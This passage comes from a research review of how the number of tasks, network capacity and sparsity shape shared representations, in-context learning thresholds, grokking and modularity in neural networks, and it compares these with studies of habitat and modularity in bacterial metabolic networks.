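Tasks can also share a representation without any part of the network doing a separate job. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, measured how many tasks it takes for such a representation to form. Their stimuli varied along five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of berries. The network received these variables in a scrambled form, in which each input unit responded to particular combinations of their values. Each task split the stimuli into two classes with a randomly chosen flat boundary through the space of the five variables.

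They called a representation abstract if a simple classifier trained on one half of that space also worked on the other half. For example, a classifier that learned to tell red berries from blue ones using only round berries should also work on long ones. A stricter test was whether a simple readout of a variable's exact value, trained on one half, also worked on the other.

With one task, the representation collapsed onto a line that encoded little beyond the answer to that task. With two tasks, it became roughly a plane. The simple classifier exceeded 90% in the untrained half with eight tasks, and the stricter measure passed its r² threshold of 0.8 with nine. Changing the tasks affected these numbers less than one might expect.

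| Type of task | Tasks needed for 90% classification | Tasks needed for an r² of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes equally common | 8 | 9 |
| One class much more common | 9 | 9 |
| Feedback on only one task per example | 11 | 14 |
| Each task covers only part of the space | 14 | 14 |

The reason for a threshold near the number of variables is geometric. Let x be the five variables, A a matrix with one row for each of P tasks, r(x) the activity in the last hidden layer and W the output weights. In a simplified version of the network, the error on one example is

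L = ½ |sign(Ax) − W r(x)|².

Training therefore strengthens the part of r(x) that carries the P answers. With D variables, these answers vary in about min(P, D) independent directions. Three tasks need about three directions, so two of the five dimensions can disappear. Twenty tasks still need only about five, and a code that tracks the variables works for all of them. The theorem by Du and colleagues requires at least twice as many tasks as shared features, which would be ten here. Ten may be close to the eight or nine by coincidence, but both numbers grow with the number of things the tasks share, not with the number of examples.

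Johnston and Fusi also tried tasks without this common structure. They divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to one of two classes. Even two divisions per variable give 32 cells, and the answers to one such task reveal little about the answers to another. Fifteen grid tasks alone did not produce an abstract representation. Adding them to 15 ordinary tasks made the representation only moderately less abstract, and it stayed strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks. The ordinary tasks were enough even as a minority because they all pushed the representation in the same few directions, while each grid task pushed it in a different one.

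All the tasks share one hidden layer by design, as in Baxter's model, so the experiment does not show whether a network would develop a shared layer on its own.

### Sparsity and recombination

Penalizing weights is less drastic than repeatedly pruning them. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to compute five functions of two binary numbers at once: a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b). Each function had its own outputs. The networks had three hidden layers of 300 units. Training penalized weights in proportion to their absolute size, at strengths of 0, 1, 5 and 10, with 30 runs at each strength.

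The researchers silenced each weight in turn, measured the effect on every function, and selected the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most for each function. They call each function's selection a functional token. A network reduced to one functional token kept much of its accuracy on that function and lost accuracy on the others.

To measure specialisation, they calculated what share p of a weight's total importance belonged to each of the five functions. Their score M rescales the sum of the squared shares:

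M = (Σp² − 0.2)/0.8,

averaged over the selected weights, with important weights counting for more. A weight that matters equally for all five functions scores 0, one that matters for two functions equally scores 0.375, and one that matters for a single function scores 1.

Without a penalty, the median M after 5,000 rounds of training was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights of the three hidden layers. These values are partly built in, because a weight counts towards a function only if it is in the top quarter for that function. With a penalty of 1, the second and third layers reached 0.44 and 0.48. With a penalty of 5, the third layer reached 0.88, which is about what M would be if 95% of each weight's importance belonged to one function. A penalty of 10 gave nearly the same value, 0.87. The second layer levelled off at intermediate values, and the first remained comparatively unspecialised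 at every penalty strength.

Under the penalty, early layers kept computations that several functions used and later layers specialised, so the networks did not split into five separate parts. A penalty on squared weights had a much weaker effect, because it shrinks weights without removing them. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* found the same pattern in agents that move around a grid. As the connection cost increased, modules separated first in the later layers. Even at the highest cost, both movement modules still received information about which key to fetch.

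Shi and colleagues also tested reuse by rebuilding a(a+b) from the tokens for simpler functions. In one version, the addition token computed a+b, and the multiplication token received the rounded result and a. In the other, separate tokens computed a² and ab, and the addition token added the results. Neither version involved retraining. At penalties of 5 and 10, both matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a+b).

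This is stronger evidence than a cluster or a high M, because the adder and the multiplier worked in a different arrangement from the one in training. But the researchers routed the values themselves, taking the output of one token and placing it on the right inputs of the next, a step that Csordás and colleagues found networks do not learn easily. The result doesn't indicate that the network itself used its adder when it computed a(a+b). The target was also one of the five training functions. Rebuilding the sixth function in the task family, b(a+b), which the main networks never learned, would better test whether the parts extend to new problems.

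Recombination also worked without a sparsity penalty, although the tokens were then larger, more diffuse and harder to separate.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave the error on one function five times the usual weight, which increased that function's share of training without changing the number of tasks. Emphasising ab or a(a+b) improved all five functions on average. Emphasising either square improved that square but made the others worse, and emphasising a+b made even addition worse. The effect of extra training on one task therefore depends on the task, so counting training examples would be a poor substitute for counting contexts.

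### Number of tasks, capacity and sparsity together

Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, varied both the number of tasks and the size of the network. They drew on Yang and colleagues' 20 tasks and used networks of 64, 32, 25 and 16 units. The modularity of the wiring was not clearly related to the number of tasks in the networks of 64 and 32 units, but it rose with the number of tasks in those of 25 and 16. At 16 units, the networks trained on only three tasks were clearly the least modular.

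The small networks also performed worse on average, because they lacked the capacity for so many tasks. Modularity therefore changed with the number of tasks only where the tasks overloaded the network. Wu and Gu suggest that modules allow efficient reuse of scarce circuits, but they measured Q from the weights and did not test whether any part of a network served several tasks.

They also compared two ways to make a network sparse. Some networks began with 84 units and no connections, then gained 10 connections every 500 batches, up to 800. Others had 800 connections from the start. The growing networks became more modular than the others under all three rules for placing connections, including a purely random one, so the order in which connections appear matters even when the final number is the same.

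A later study by Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture*, extends this work. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, emergent modularity depends on the demands of the tasks, the capacity of the network and the way connections grow. Networks that kept the learned pattern of connections but started again with new weights learned better, especially when capacity was limited. These networks reused only a layout for learning, whereas the recombined tokens kept their learned weights.

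Béna and Goodman came to a similar view of capacity in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, the later account of their two-digit networks. Specialisation emerged only when the environment had separable features, and mainly when resources were tight. The type of constraint matters too. In *Growing Brains* (2023), recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks with a penalty on connection length developed functional modules whose units were also close together in space. A plain penalty on absolute weights, like Shi and colleagues', did not produce these spatial modules.

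The findings on capacity seem to conflict, since large networks shared a ring between two tasks, while Csordás and colleagues' networks shared weights only when they ran out of free ones. The amount of extra routing that sharing requires may explain the difference. When tasks have common inputs and outputs, sharing needs almost no extra routing and can begin with two tasks, even if capacity is plentiful. When each task has its own inputs or outputs, gradient descent finds separate parts more easily, and sharing may need a network with no free weights or a deliberate bias toward sharing. Training order may also contribute, because the scrambled-digit tasks arrived one at a time, while the tasks that shared a ring trained together and could shape it jointly.

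Only some of this evidence comes from varying the number of tasks. Johnston and Fusi did this most systematically, and Wu and Gu varied the number of tasks together with network size. Driscoll and colleagues compared networks trained on one, two and 15 tasks, and compared pretraining on two tasks with pretraining on 14. Patil and colleagues varied the number of outputs that use a subfunction, which is close to varying the number of tasks. The number of tasks was fixed at 20 in Yang and colleagues' main networks and at five in Shi and colleagues', and the double addition always had two sums, so these results show what forms at a given number of tasks but not how many tasks it takes.

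None of these studies independently varied the number of tasks, the network's capacity and the strength of a sparsity penalty. The evidence so far suggests that adding tasks helps mainly until the training tasks cover the variables or subproblems that new tasks will need, and that sparsity mostly affects how cleanly the resulting parts separate. Training Shi and colleagues' networks on two to six functions, at several widths and penalty strengths, would test whether the two effects differ in this way with few resources.

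## How many tasks it takes before a network learns a general rule

Multitask networks rarely learn more than a few dozen tasks, because each task usually needs its own input or output. Language models can take on a new task without a dedicated input or output. They can often infer the task from a few worked examples in a prompt and perform it on the next case, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Researchers study it in small networks, where they can vary the number of training tasks from a handful to more than a million and see when a network stops relying on tasks it has stored.

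### Storing tasks or inferring them

In the standard experiment, each task is a hidden list of d numbers, w. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a sequence of inputs and answers from a single task, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Each input x is a random list of d numbers, and its answer is y = w·x + noise, where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The network predicts each answer from the examples before it, so it has to work out something about w.

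The researchers draw T tasks at random before training, and every training sequence uses one of them. A network can then estimate w in two ways. It can store the T tasks and check which of them fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ qᵢwᵢ, with qᵢ proportional to exp[ −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ].

The sum over j covers the examples so far, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights qᵢ add up to 1. This is the memorising solution. The generalising solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

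ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. This formula doesn't include the training tasks, and it is the best predictor when w is drawn from the full distribution of tasks.

Suppose d = 1, so that each task is a slope, the only training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The network is given the examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) from a new task with a slope of 0.5, and must predict the answer for x = 3. The memorising solution gives nearly all the weight to the slope of 1, which fits the examples badly but far better than −1 does. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.5/5.25, or about 0.48.

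| Task | Correct answer at x = 3 | Memorising | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, slope 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.43 |
| From training, slope 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

The second row uses the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2). Ridge regression does slightly worse there because it allows for slopes that never occur in training. Training only measures performance on the training tasks, so with any finite number of tasks the memorising solution has the lower training error. A network that ends up close to ridge regression therefore has a higher training error than it could have reached.

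### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that networks learn a general rule instead of memorizing their training tasks, provided there are enough tasks. The main experiments used tasks with 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples per sequence, and a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 128 (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each position). Each network trained on 128 million sequences.

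With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error matched that of the memorising solution. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising solution. To test for a definite threshold, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and doubled or quadrupled the number of sequences. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression when there were up to 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more.

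The same extra repetition therefore had opposite effects depending on the number of distinct tasks. In the basic runs, a network with 1,024 tasks saw each one about 125,000 times and still did worse than ridge regression on new tasks, while a network with 32,768 tasks saw each one only about 3,900 times and matched ridge regression. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a related problem. With the total fixed at 1.2 million training prompts, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap between performance on old and new tasks, even though each task had an eighth as many prompts.

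The threshold depended on the network and the problem. A smaller transformer, with 4 layers and a width of 64, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Its threshold and its number of weights were both about an eighth of the main network's, but the threshold isn't proportional to the number of weights in general, since widening the main network didn't change it. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold but also made performance worse.

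Raventós and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions, training a 12-layer network large enough for the hardest case. The threshold was roughly 16,384 tasks at 8 dimensions, 32,768 at 16 and 65,536 at 32, or about 2,048 tasks per dimension. The memorising solution also approaches ridge regression when the stored tasks fill the space of possible tasks densely enough, but the number of tasks required grows exponentially with the dimension. The networks approached ridge regression with far fewer tasks, so they must have done something other than match new tasks to their nearest stored neighbours.

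### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed an explanation for why a network would settle for the solution with the higher training error. They treat its behaviour as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising solutions. The weight on memorising depends on

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's training error is than the generalising solution's, and ΔC is how much more complex the memorising solution is. The constants γ and α describe how quickly training takes up evidence. The network mostly generalises when η is negative and mostly memorises when it is positive.

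Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network learns the simpler, general solution. The first term grows with N and eventually overtakes the complexity term. More tasks delay this because a longer list of tasks is more complex to store and has a smaller advantage over ridge regression. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that four times as many tasks make ΔC four times as large and ΔL half as large. Then N^0.5 has to be 8 times as large before memorising takes over, which means 64 times as many steps. Because the delay grows so steeply with the number of tasks, it looks like a threshold in a training run of fixed length.

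The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each solution, and fitted three constants for each set of 11 training runs. For regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. In three of the classification conditions, it worked only after they multiplied the size of the general solution's code by five, so the measure of complexity is still rough. Networks with wider internal layers memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty on complexity.

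On this account, there is no number of tasks beyond which more training can only help generalisation, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues concluded. Wurgaft and colleagues refuted that conclusion directly by training networks on 256 and 512 regression tasks with 8 dimensions for 100,000 steps. The networks generalised throughout and kept moving closer to ridge regression, but they moved towards the memorising solution even faster. Tracking only the distance to ridge regression would not reveal this.

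The refutation is weaker than it sounds, because 512 tasks is well below both thresholds Raventós and colleagues reported at 8 dimensions, and the noise was only an eighth as large. They also trained their small network for 2 million steps with larger batches, and its threshold didn't move, but no finite run can rule out a later return to memorising. Under the formula, generalisation can also last indefinitely in practice if there are so many tasks that the two solutions make nearly the same predictions and ΔL is close to zero.

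### One task per dimension

Theory predicts that a much simpler network needs far fewer tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) analysed linear attention in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. Linear attention is a simplified transformer layer that, for this problem, reduces to a d × (d + 1) table of adjustable numbers. They credit Lu and colleagues with showing that its behaviour changes abruptly when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions, d, if the tasks vary equally in every direction.

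In the simplest case, a network trained on T tasks in d dimensions has an avoidable error of about 1 − T/d on a new task, where 1 is the error from always guessing zero. With 80 dimensions, 40 tasks leave about half the error and 80 tasks remove it. As in Johnston and Fusi's networks, 40 tasks span only 40 directions. The network can lower its training error by ignoring the other 40, but on average half of a new task's variation lies in them.

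Letey and colleagues extended this to training tasks that vary in only some directions. If the tasks vary in 40 of the 80 directions, the change to a general rule comes at 40 tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help after that, and half the avoidable error remains on a new task that varies in all 80 directions. This matches what Tripuraneni and colleagues' coverage number implies for shared features.

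The result assumes sequences much longer than the number of dimensions and a very large number of them. The simulations that confirmed it used 6,400 examples per sequence for 80 dimensions, while Raventós and colleagues used two examples per dimension. When sequences are shorter, more training tasks can raise the error on new tasks if the new tasks vary mostly in directions where the training tasks vary little. With few training tasks, training on a narrower range of tasks than the network will later face can also help.

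The transitions at one task per dimension and at about 2,048 tasks probably measure different things. One task per dimension is enough for the training tasks to reveal every direction in which tasks vary. Linear attention cannot store more tasks than that individually, so it can then do little except generalise. An 8-layer transformer can store thousands of tasks, and needs many more before it stops doing so. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that higher dimensions require more tasks, and identifies separate memorising and generalising regimes as the number of tasks grows.

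### Thresholds from speed and from capacity

In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the threshold depends on training time, whereas in the theory of linear attention it depends on what the network can represent. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both kinds of threshold in one network and traced the circuits responsible.

The tasks were Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states and its own 10 × 10 table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. The network was a transformer with 2 layers and a width of 64. It received a sequence from one of T chains and had to predict the next state.

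The generalising circuit is an induction head. Its first layer records which state came before each position, and its second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. The memorising circuit encodes each pair of neighbouring states and averages the codes over the whole sequence into a compact summary called a task vector. It uses this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities. When the researchers took a task vector from one chain and inserted it while the network was processing another, the network predicted with the first chain's probabilities.

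The induction head formed only with more than about 94 chains. Near that number, runs that differed only in their random starting weights either formed it early or hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the induction head and memorisation. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising gets slower as chains are added. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, and the other then receives weaker training signals. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit wins, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

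They tested this by changing only how fast the network learned each circuit. Slowing down the training of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the memorising circuit the identity of the chain, which made memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. Neither change affected what the tasks had in common. The number of tasks needed to learn a general rule can therefore differ tenfold even when the tasks are the same and the network is nearly the same.

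Above 94 chains, the network learned the general rule first, but memorising often replaced it later. The delay before this happened grew with the number of chains, T, roughly as (7,000 − T)⁻². By this formula, the delay is about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and becomes infinite at 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, put this limit at about 5,000. Both limits are extrapolations, because a finite run can't show that the rule would last forever.

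This upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, it grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a point. Removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold. In this network, 94 chains were enough for a general rule to form, but making that rule permanent would take perhaps 50 to 75 times as many.

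This largely reconciles the earlier results. Between the two thresholds, a network generalises and then gradually stops, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Above the capacity threshold, it keeps generalising, as Raventós and colleagues claimed. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for a model of documents drawn from a mixture of topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the in-context solution appears first, lasts longer the more topics there are, and is then replaced by a specialised one.

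### The number of examples of a single task

A network trained on only one task can also either memorise or generalise, and the number that matters then is the number of training examples. The best-known cases involve grokking, in which a network first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples, and starts to generalise only after much more training.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs. The network can store the answer for each training pair, or it can learn a rule that works for all of them. Both solutions fit the training data, but training also includes a penalty on the size of the weights, called weight decay:

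loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights).

Making the correct answers more confident lowers the prediction error but takes larger weights, so the penalty favours the circuit that produces a given level of confidence with smaller weights. Each additional pair increases the weights the memorising circuit needs, while those the rule needs stay the same size. Above a critical dataset size, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than the memorising circuit, by the same logic as the break-even formula for sharing parts. Grokking is slow because the memorising circuit forms sooner, and training then gradually shifts weight to the more efficient rule.

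The researchers separately checked how large a network's weights had to be to reach a given confidence. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

The argument also implies that a network should lose the rule if its dataset shrinks below the critical size. The researchers trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply to almost zero, although the networks had seen nothing that contradicted the rule. Kashtan and Alon's circuits similarly lost their modules once the goal stopped changing.

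The critical size for addition was somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or about 12% of the total. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six networks generalised only partially, as expected if the two circuits were almost equally efficient.

Changing the strength of weight decay didn't move the critical size, but it did move Raventós and colleagues' threshold. The difference makes sense because both solutions to the addition task fit the training data perfectly, so only the relative size of their weight penalties matters. In the regression task, the memorising solution fits better, so a stronger penalty can change which solution is better overall.

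Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to produce efficient circuits.

### The ratio of inferred facts to basic facts

In the addition task, the number of basic items stays at 113 however many pairs the network sees. Adding examples therefore also increases the number of examples per item, so the experiment can't show whether the total or the number per item matters. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*.

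The networks were 8-layer transformers with a width of 768, trained on invented facts about 2,000 entities, each with 20 basic facts. One basic fact might be that Ann's boss is Ben, and another that Ben's home is Rome. Together these imply the inferred fact that the home of Ann's boss is Rome. Each network trained on all the basic facts and some of the inferred ones, and had to complete inferred facts it had not seen.

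With 7.2 inferred facts for every basic fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9% of the unseen inferred facts right. It approached perfect accuracy on them after about 50 times as many steps. With a ratio of 18, it reached 97% before it had finished fitting the training data. When the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding entities and kept the ratio at 9, generalisation lagged behind fitting by as much as before. They concluded that the critical factor is the distribution of the data, not its size.

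A rough count of what each solution must store explains why. If there are A basic facts and φ inferred facts per basic fact, memorising takes A(1 + φ) entries. The general circuit looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or 2A entries. Memorising therefore takes at least 4.1 times as many entries when φ is 7.2, and at least 9.5 times as many when φ is 18. Adding entities increases A but doesn't change these multiples.

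By this count, the general circuit is more efficient once φ exceeds 1, but networks seem to need a higher ratio. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up, estimates that transformers of this type need a ratio of about 3.6 to generalise slowly and up to 18 to generalise quickly, though both figures are approximate and depend on the architecture. It also defines the ratio separately for each relation, such as "boss" or "home", so a high average would not be enough for a relation that rarely appears in inferred facts.

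The second copy of the facts matters as much to reuse as the ratio does. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the basic facts and never used them in an inferred fact during training. The network learned these facts individually but could not combine them, even after 2 million training steps. Because training never required combining them, the network did not copy them into the upper layers, where it retrieved the second fact. It had learned a general rule for combining facts, but not a shared store of facts that both steps of an inference could use.

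The result was different when the network had to compare two entities, for example by age. It could look up both values simultaneously in the same lower layers, so it needed only one copy of the facts, and it could also compare entities whose facts had never appeared in a training comparison. Sharing weights between layers, which lets one copy serve both steps, also improved results on the combining task. As with Csordás and colleagues' two adders, the network shared a part when the layout made sharing easy and otherwise built a duplicate.

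### Why the thresholds don't carry over

| System | What the count measures | Where the change comes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, regression (theory) | Tasks per dimension | 1 |
| 4 layers, width 64, regression with 8 dimensions | Tasks | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| 8 layers, width 128, regression with 8 dimensions | Tasks | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 2 layers, width 64, chains with 10 states | Tasks | About 94 for the rule to form, perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 for it to last |
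| 1 layer, addition with 113 numbers | Examples of one task | Somewhat below 1,500 |
| 8 layers, width 768, combined facts | Inferred facts per basic fact | About 3.6 (slow) to 18 (fast) |

Several of these numbers can't be converted into one another because they have different units. Each task in the regression experiments is a separate context, while each pair of numbers in the addition experiment is one example within a single context.

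Even when the unit is the same, the number depends on how hard it is for a particular network to memorise and how quickly it learns each solution. Gibson and colleagues moved their threshold tenfold by changing only these learning speeds. The length of training matters too, because a run that stops early can end while the network still uses a general rule that memorising would later replace. Studies also define the threshold differently. Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where more training starts to help on new tasks, while Gibson and colleagues looked for the point where a particular circuit appears.

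Counting tasks also leaves out how they differ. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity by the low-dimensional spaces in which the tasks lie. It shows that suitable training tasks let a network handle new tasks from regions where the training distribution has none.

The direction of the effects does carry over. More distinct tasks, or more inferred facts per basic fact, favour the general rule. More capacity to memorise and more training on a small set of tasks work against it. Nobody knows how to divide a large language model's training data into tasks, so there is no count to compare with any row of the table.

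### A general rule and a reused part

The regression experiments don't show whether a single reusable part of the network produces its answers, even when the network appears to apply ridge regression to every task. They mostly compare the network's answers with those of the two formulas, and a large model could reach similar accuracy with a collection of partial rules. The tasks are also very alike, since they share the same inputs, outputs and form, and differ only in the numbers in w.

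Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits, and their results show that reuse doesn't require a general rule. The induction head serves every chain. In the memorising circuit, the same layers encode the pairs, form the task vector and look up the answer for every chain. Even with only a few chains, the network uses the same part for all of them, though it fails on any chain outside its stored set. Conversely, Wang and colleagues' network has a general rule, but that rule depends on two separate copies of the same facts.

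Experiments that count tasks would have to include a second kind of problem to measure how much repetition a reusable component needs. For example, a network could learn both regression and a task that requires estimating w for another purpose, such as choosing the input with the largest answer. If disabling one circuit damaged both abilities, and that circuit estimated w in both tasks, the network would have reused its estimator. The number of regression tasks needed for this reuse could be quite different from the number needed for accurate predictions.

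## Observations of bacteria and of large language models

The experiments so far used tasks that researchers chose, often with shared subproblems built in. Nobody designed bacteria or large language models to test the claim about recurrence, so observing them can show whether the pattern also holds outside those experiments. These observations are less useful for finding causes. If bacteria from changeable habitats have more modular networks, the habitats may have produced the modules, modular species may have spread into more habitats, or a third factor such as genome size may have affected both.

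### Metabolic networks and habitats

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, compared the metabolic networks of 117 species of bacteria. Each node is a chemical compound, and a link joins two compounds if a reaction turns one into the other. They left out compounds such as water that take part in very many reactions. They sorted the species into six classes and ranked these by how much they expected each class's environment to vary.

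| Class, from least to most variable | Where the bacteria live | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate | Only in or on a host | 35 |
| Specialised | Places such as hot vents in the sea | 5 |
| Aquatic | Fresh water or seawater, without a host | 4 |
| Facultative | Free-living, but often with a host | 42 |
| Multiple | Several very different environments | 28 |
| Terrestrial | Soil | 3 |

Normalised modularity, Qm, rose with habitat rank (correlation 0.63). The obligate, facultative and multiple classes contain 105 of the 117 species, so the result depends mostly on the difference between the obligate class and the other two.

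Parter and colleagues interpreted this in terms of modularly varying goals, where each change of surroundings presents a new combination of subgoals. For example, a bacterium needs the amino acid histidine, which it can import when its surroundings contain some and must make when they don't.

One of their own examples complicates the link to reusable components. *E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, has two separate pathways that make the same intermediate compound. One is used to produce histidine and the other to produce purines, which are building blocks of DNA. Keeping both is useful because some environments supply histidine or purines, so the bacterium needs only the pathway for the other. *Buchnera*, a related bacterium that lives inside aphids, constantly makes histidine for its host, so its purine production can take the intermediate from the histidine pathway,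 and many of the genes serve both purposes.

So the constant environment was associated with more reuse and less modularity, while the variable environment preserved two routes to the same compound. Energy metabolism fits this pattern, since every species needs it in every environment, yet it is less modular than the parts of the network that make amino acids or vitamins. Even a solid correlation between habitat and Qm would therefore be evidence of how well functions are separated, and could mislead about how often one part serves several functions.

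### Size, missing reactions and common ancestry

Bacteria from variable habitats also tend to have larger networks, and size affects modularity scores. Parter and colleagues shrank every network to 60 compounds and still found a correlation of 0.59. When they instead removed the effect of size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24. Habitat then accounts for only about 6% of the variation that size leaves unexplained.

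In *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, Zhou and Nakhleh (2012) found that size was an even bigger problem. They built networks of enzymes instead of compounds for 1,021 species. The habitat trend reappeared, but the number of enzymes followed the same trend and had a correlation of 0.85 with normalised modularity. They then compared species with similar numbers of enzymes. Of the 16 size groups with enough species from at least two habitat classes, only four showed a significant difference between habitats.

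Chance alone would produce such a result about one time in 16, so habitat may still have a weak effect, though the test can't establish whether it is in the predicted direction. Habitat could also affect modularity partly through network size. Bacteria that live inside hosts lose genes they no longer need, and their networks may be less modular because they are smaller. That would be a real effect of a constant environment, but it wouldn't involve any advantage in adapting to new combinations of subgoals.

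Parter and colleagues also found that modules in species from variable habitats usually matched a single metabolic function, but Zhou and Nakhleh found that the modules with the best scores did not reflect specific functions.

The most serious challenge came from *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013), which repeated the comparison on 115 of the same species with better data. The correlation between habitat and modularity was 0.31 with an early version of the reaction database and −0.03 with the latest version. Takemoto analysed both versions in the same way, so the added reactions must account for the difference.

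The updated networks had on average 59% more compounds and 69% more links. In species from variable habitats, the new links tended to join compounds that were already in the network, which probably blurred its modules. In obligate bacteria, the new links more often added new compounds and whole new pathways. The original correlation may therefore partly reflect which reactions biochemists had catalogued at the time.

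The update also weakened a correlation between modularity and horizontal gene transfer, from 0.41 to a non-significant 0.15. Sun and Deem's simulations suggest that the two should be correlated. But the available measure of gene transfer detects only recent events, so the correlation is a poor test of a process that may have taken much longer.

Takemoto found some relationship with growth conditions instead. Among 383 species, bacteria that need oxygen had slightly less modular networks than the others, as did bacteria that grow at very high temperatures. An earlier paper by Takemoto, *Metabolic network modularity arising from simple growth processes* (2012), proposed a model in which networks become modular as they grow, without any change of goal. In *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, Takemoto and Borjigin (2011) found no link between modularity and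 habitat in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. But archaea have a narrow range of habitats, so this result is only weak evidence against the theory.

The 117 species also amount to fewer than 117 independent observations, because related species often inherit both their way of life and their network structure from a common ancestor. Parter and colleagues checked whether close relatives had similar modularity and found only a weak relationship. A stricter method, phylogenetically independent contrasts, uses the differences that arose after branches of the family tree split.

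In *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity in flies and mammals* (2015), Takemoto used this method on 11 species of fruit fly and 13 species of mammal, measuring habitat variability by the climates in which each species lives. In networks of compounds, modularity showed no positive correlation with habitat variability. One measure of modularity in the flies' enzyme networks had a correlation of 0.78, but the share of duplicated genes explained that measure better than habitat did. With 11 species, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

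The 2007 result is no longer good evidence that variable habitats make metabolic networks modular, but the later results don't refute the idea. Six lifestyle classes are a crude measure of how often a species' surroundings change, and they don't indicate whether successive environments share subgoals, as Kashtan and Alon's simulations required. The answer may also depend on the definition of a module. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* (Samal, Wagner and Martin, 2011) defines a module as a set of reactions whose rates can only vary together. It links modularity to the ability to live in several chemical environments, and examines whether modularity could be a by-product of that ability.

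The best way to build the networks is also unsettled. In *Metabolic Network Properties*, Pellizzaro, Gamermann and Triana Dopico (2026) rebuilt them for 10,912 organisms, linking each compound only to the compounds that contribute material to it. Compounds had an average of 3.11 links, compared with 5.69 in networks from their earlier work. They also replaced Q with another score, because Q can miss small modules and give very different divisions of a network almost equal scores. Repeating the habitat comparison on these networks, with a better record of how environments change, would be a much stronger test.

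### Parts that language models share between tasks

Researchers can test directly whether two tasks use the same part of a language model by changing the activity inside the model and observing how its output changes. They can't easily rerun a bacterium's history.

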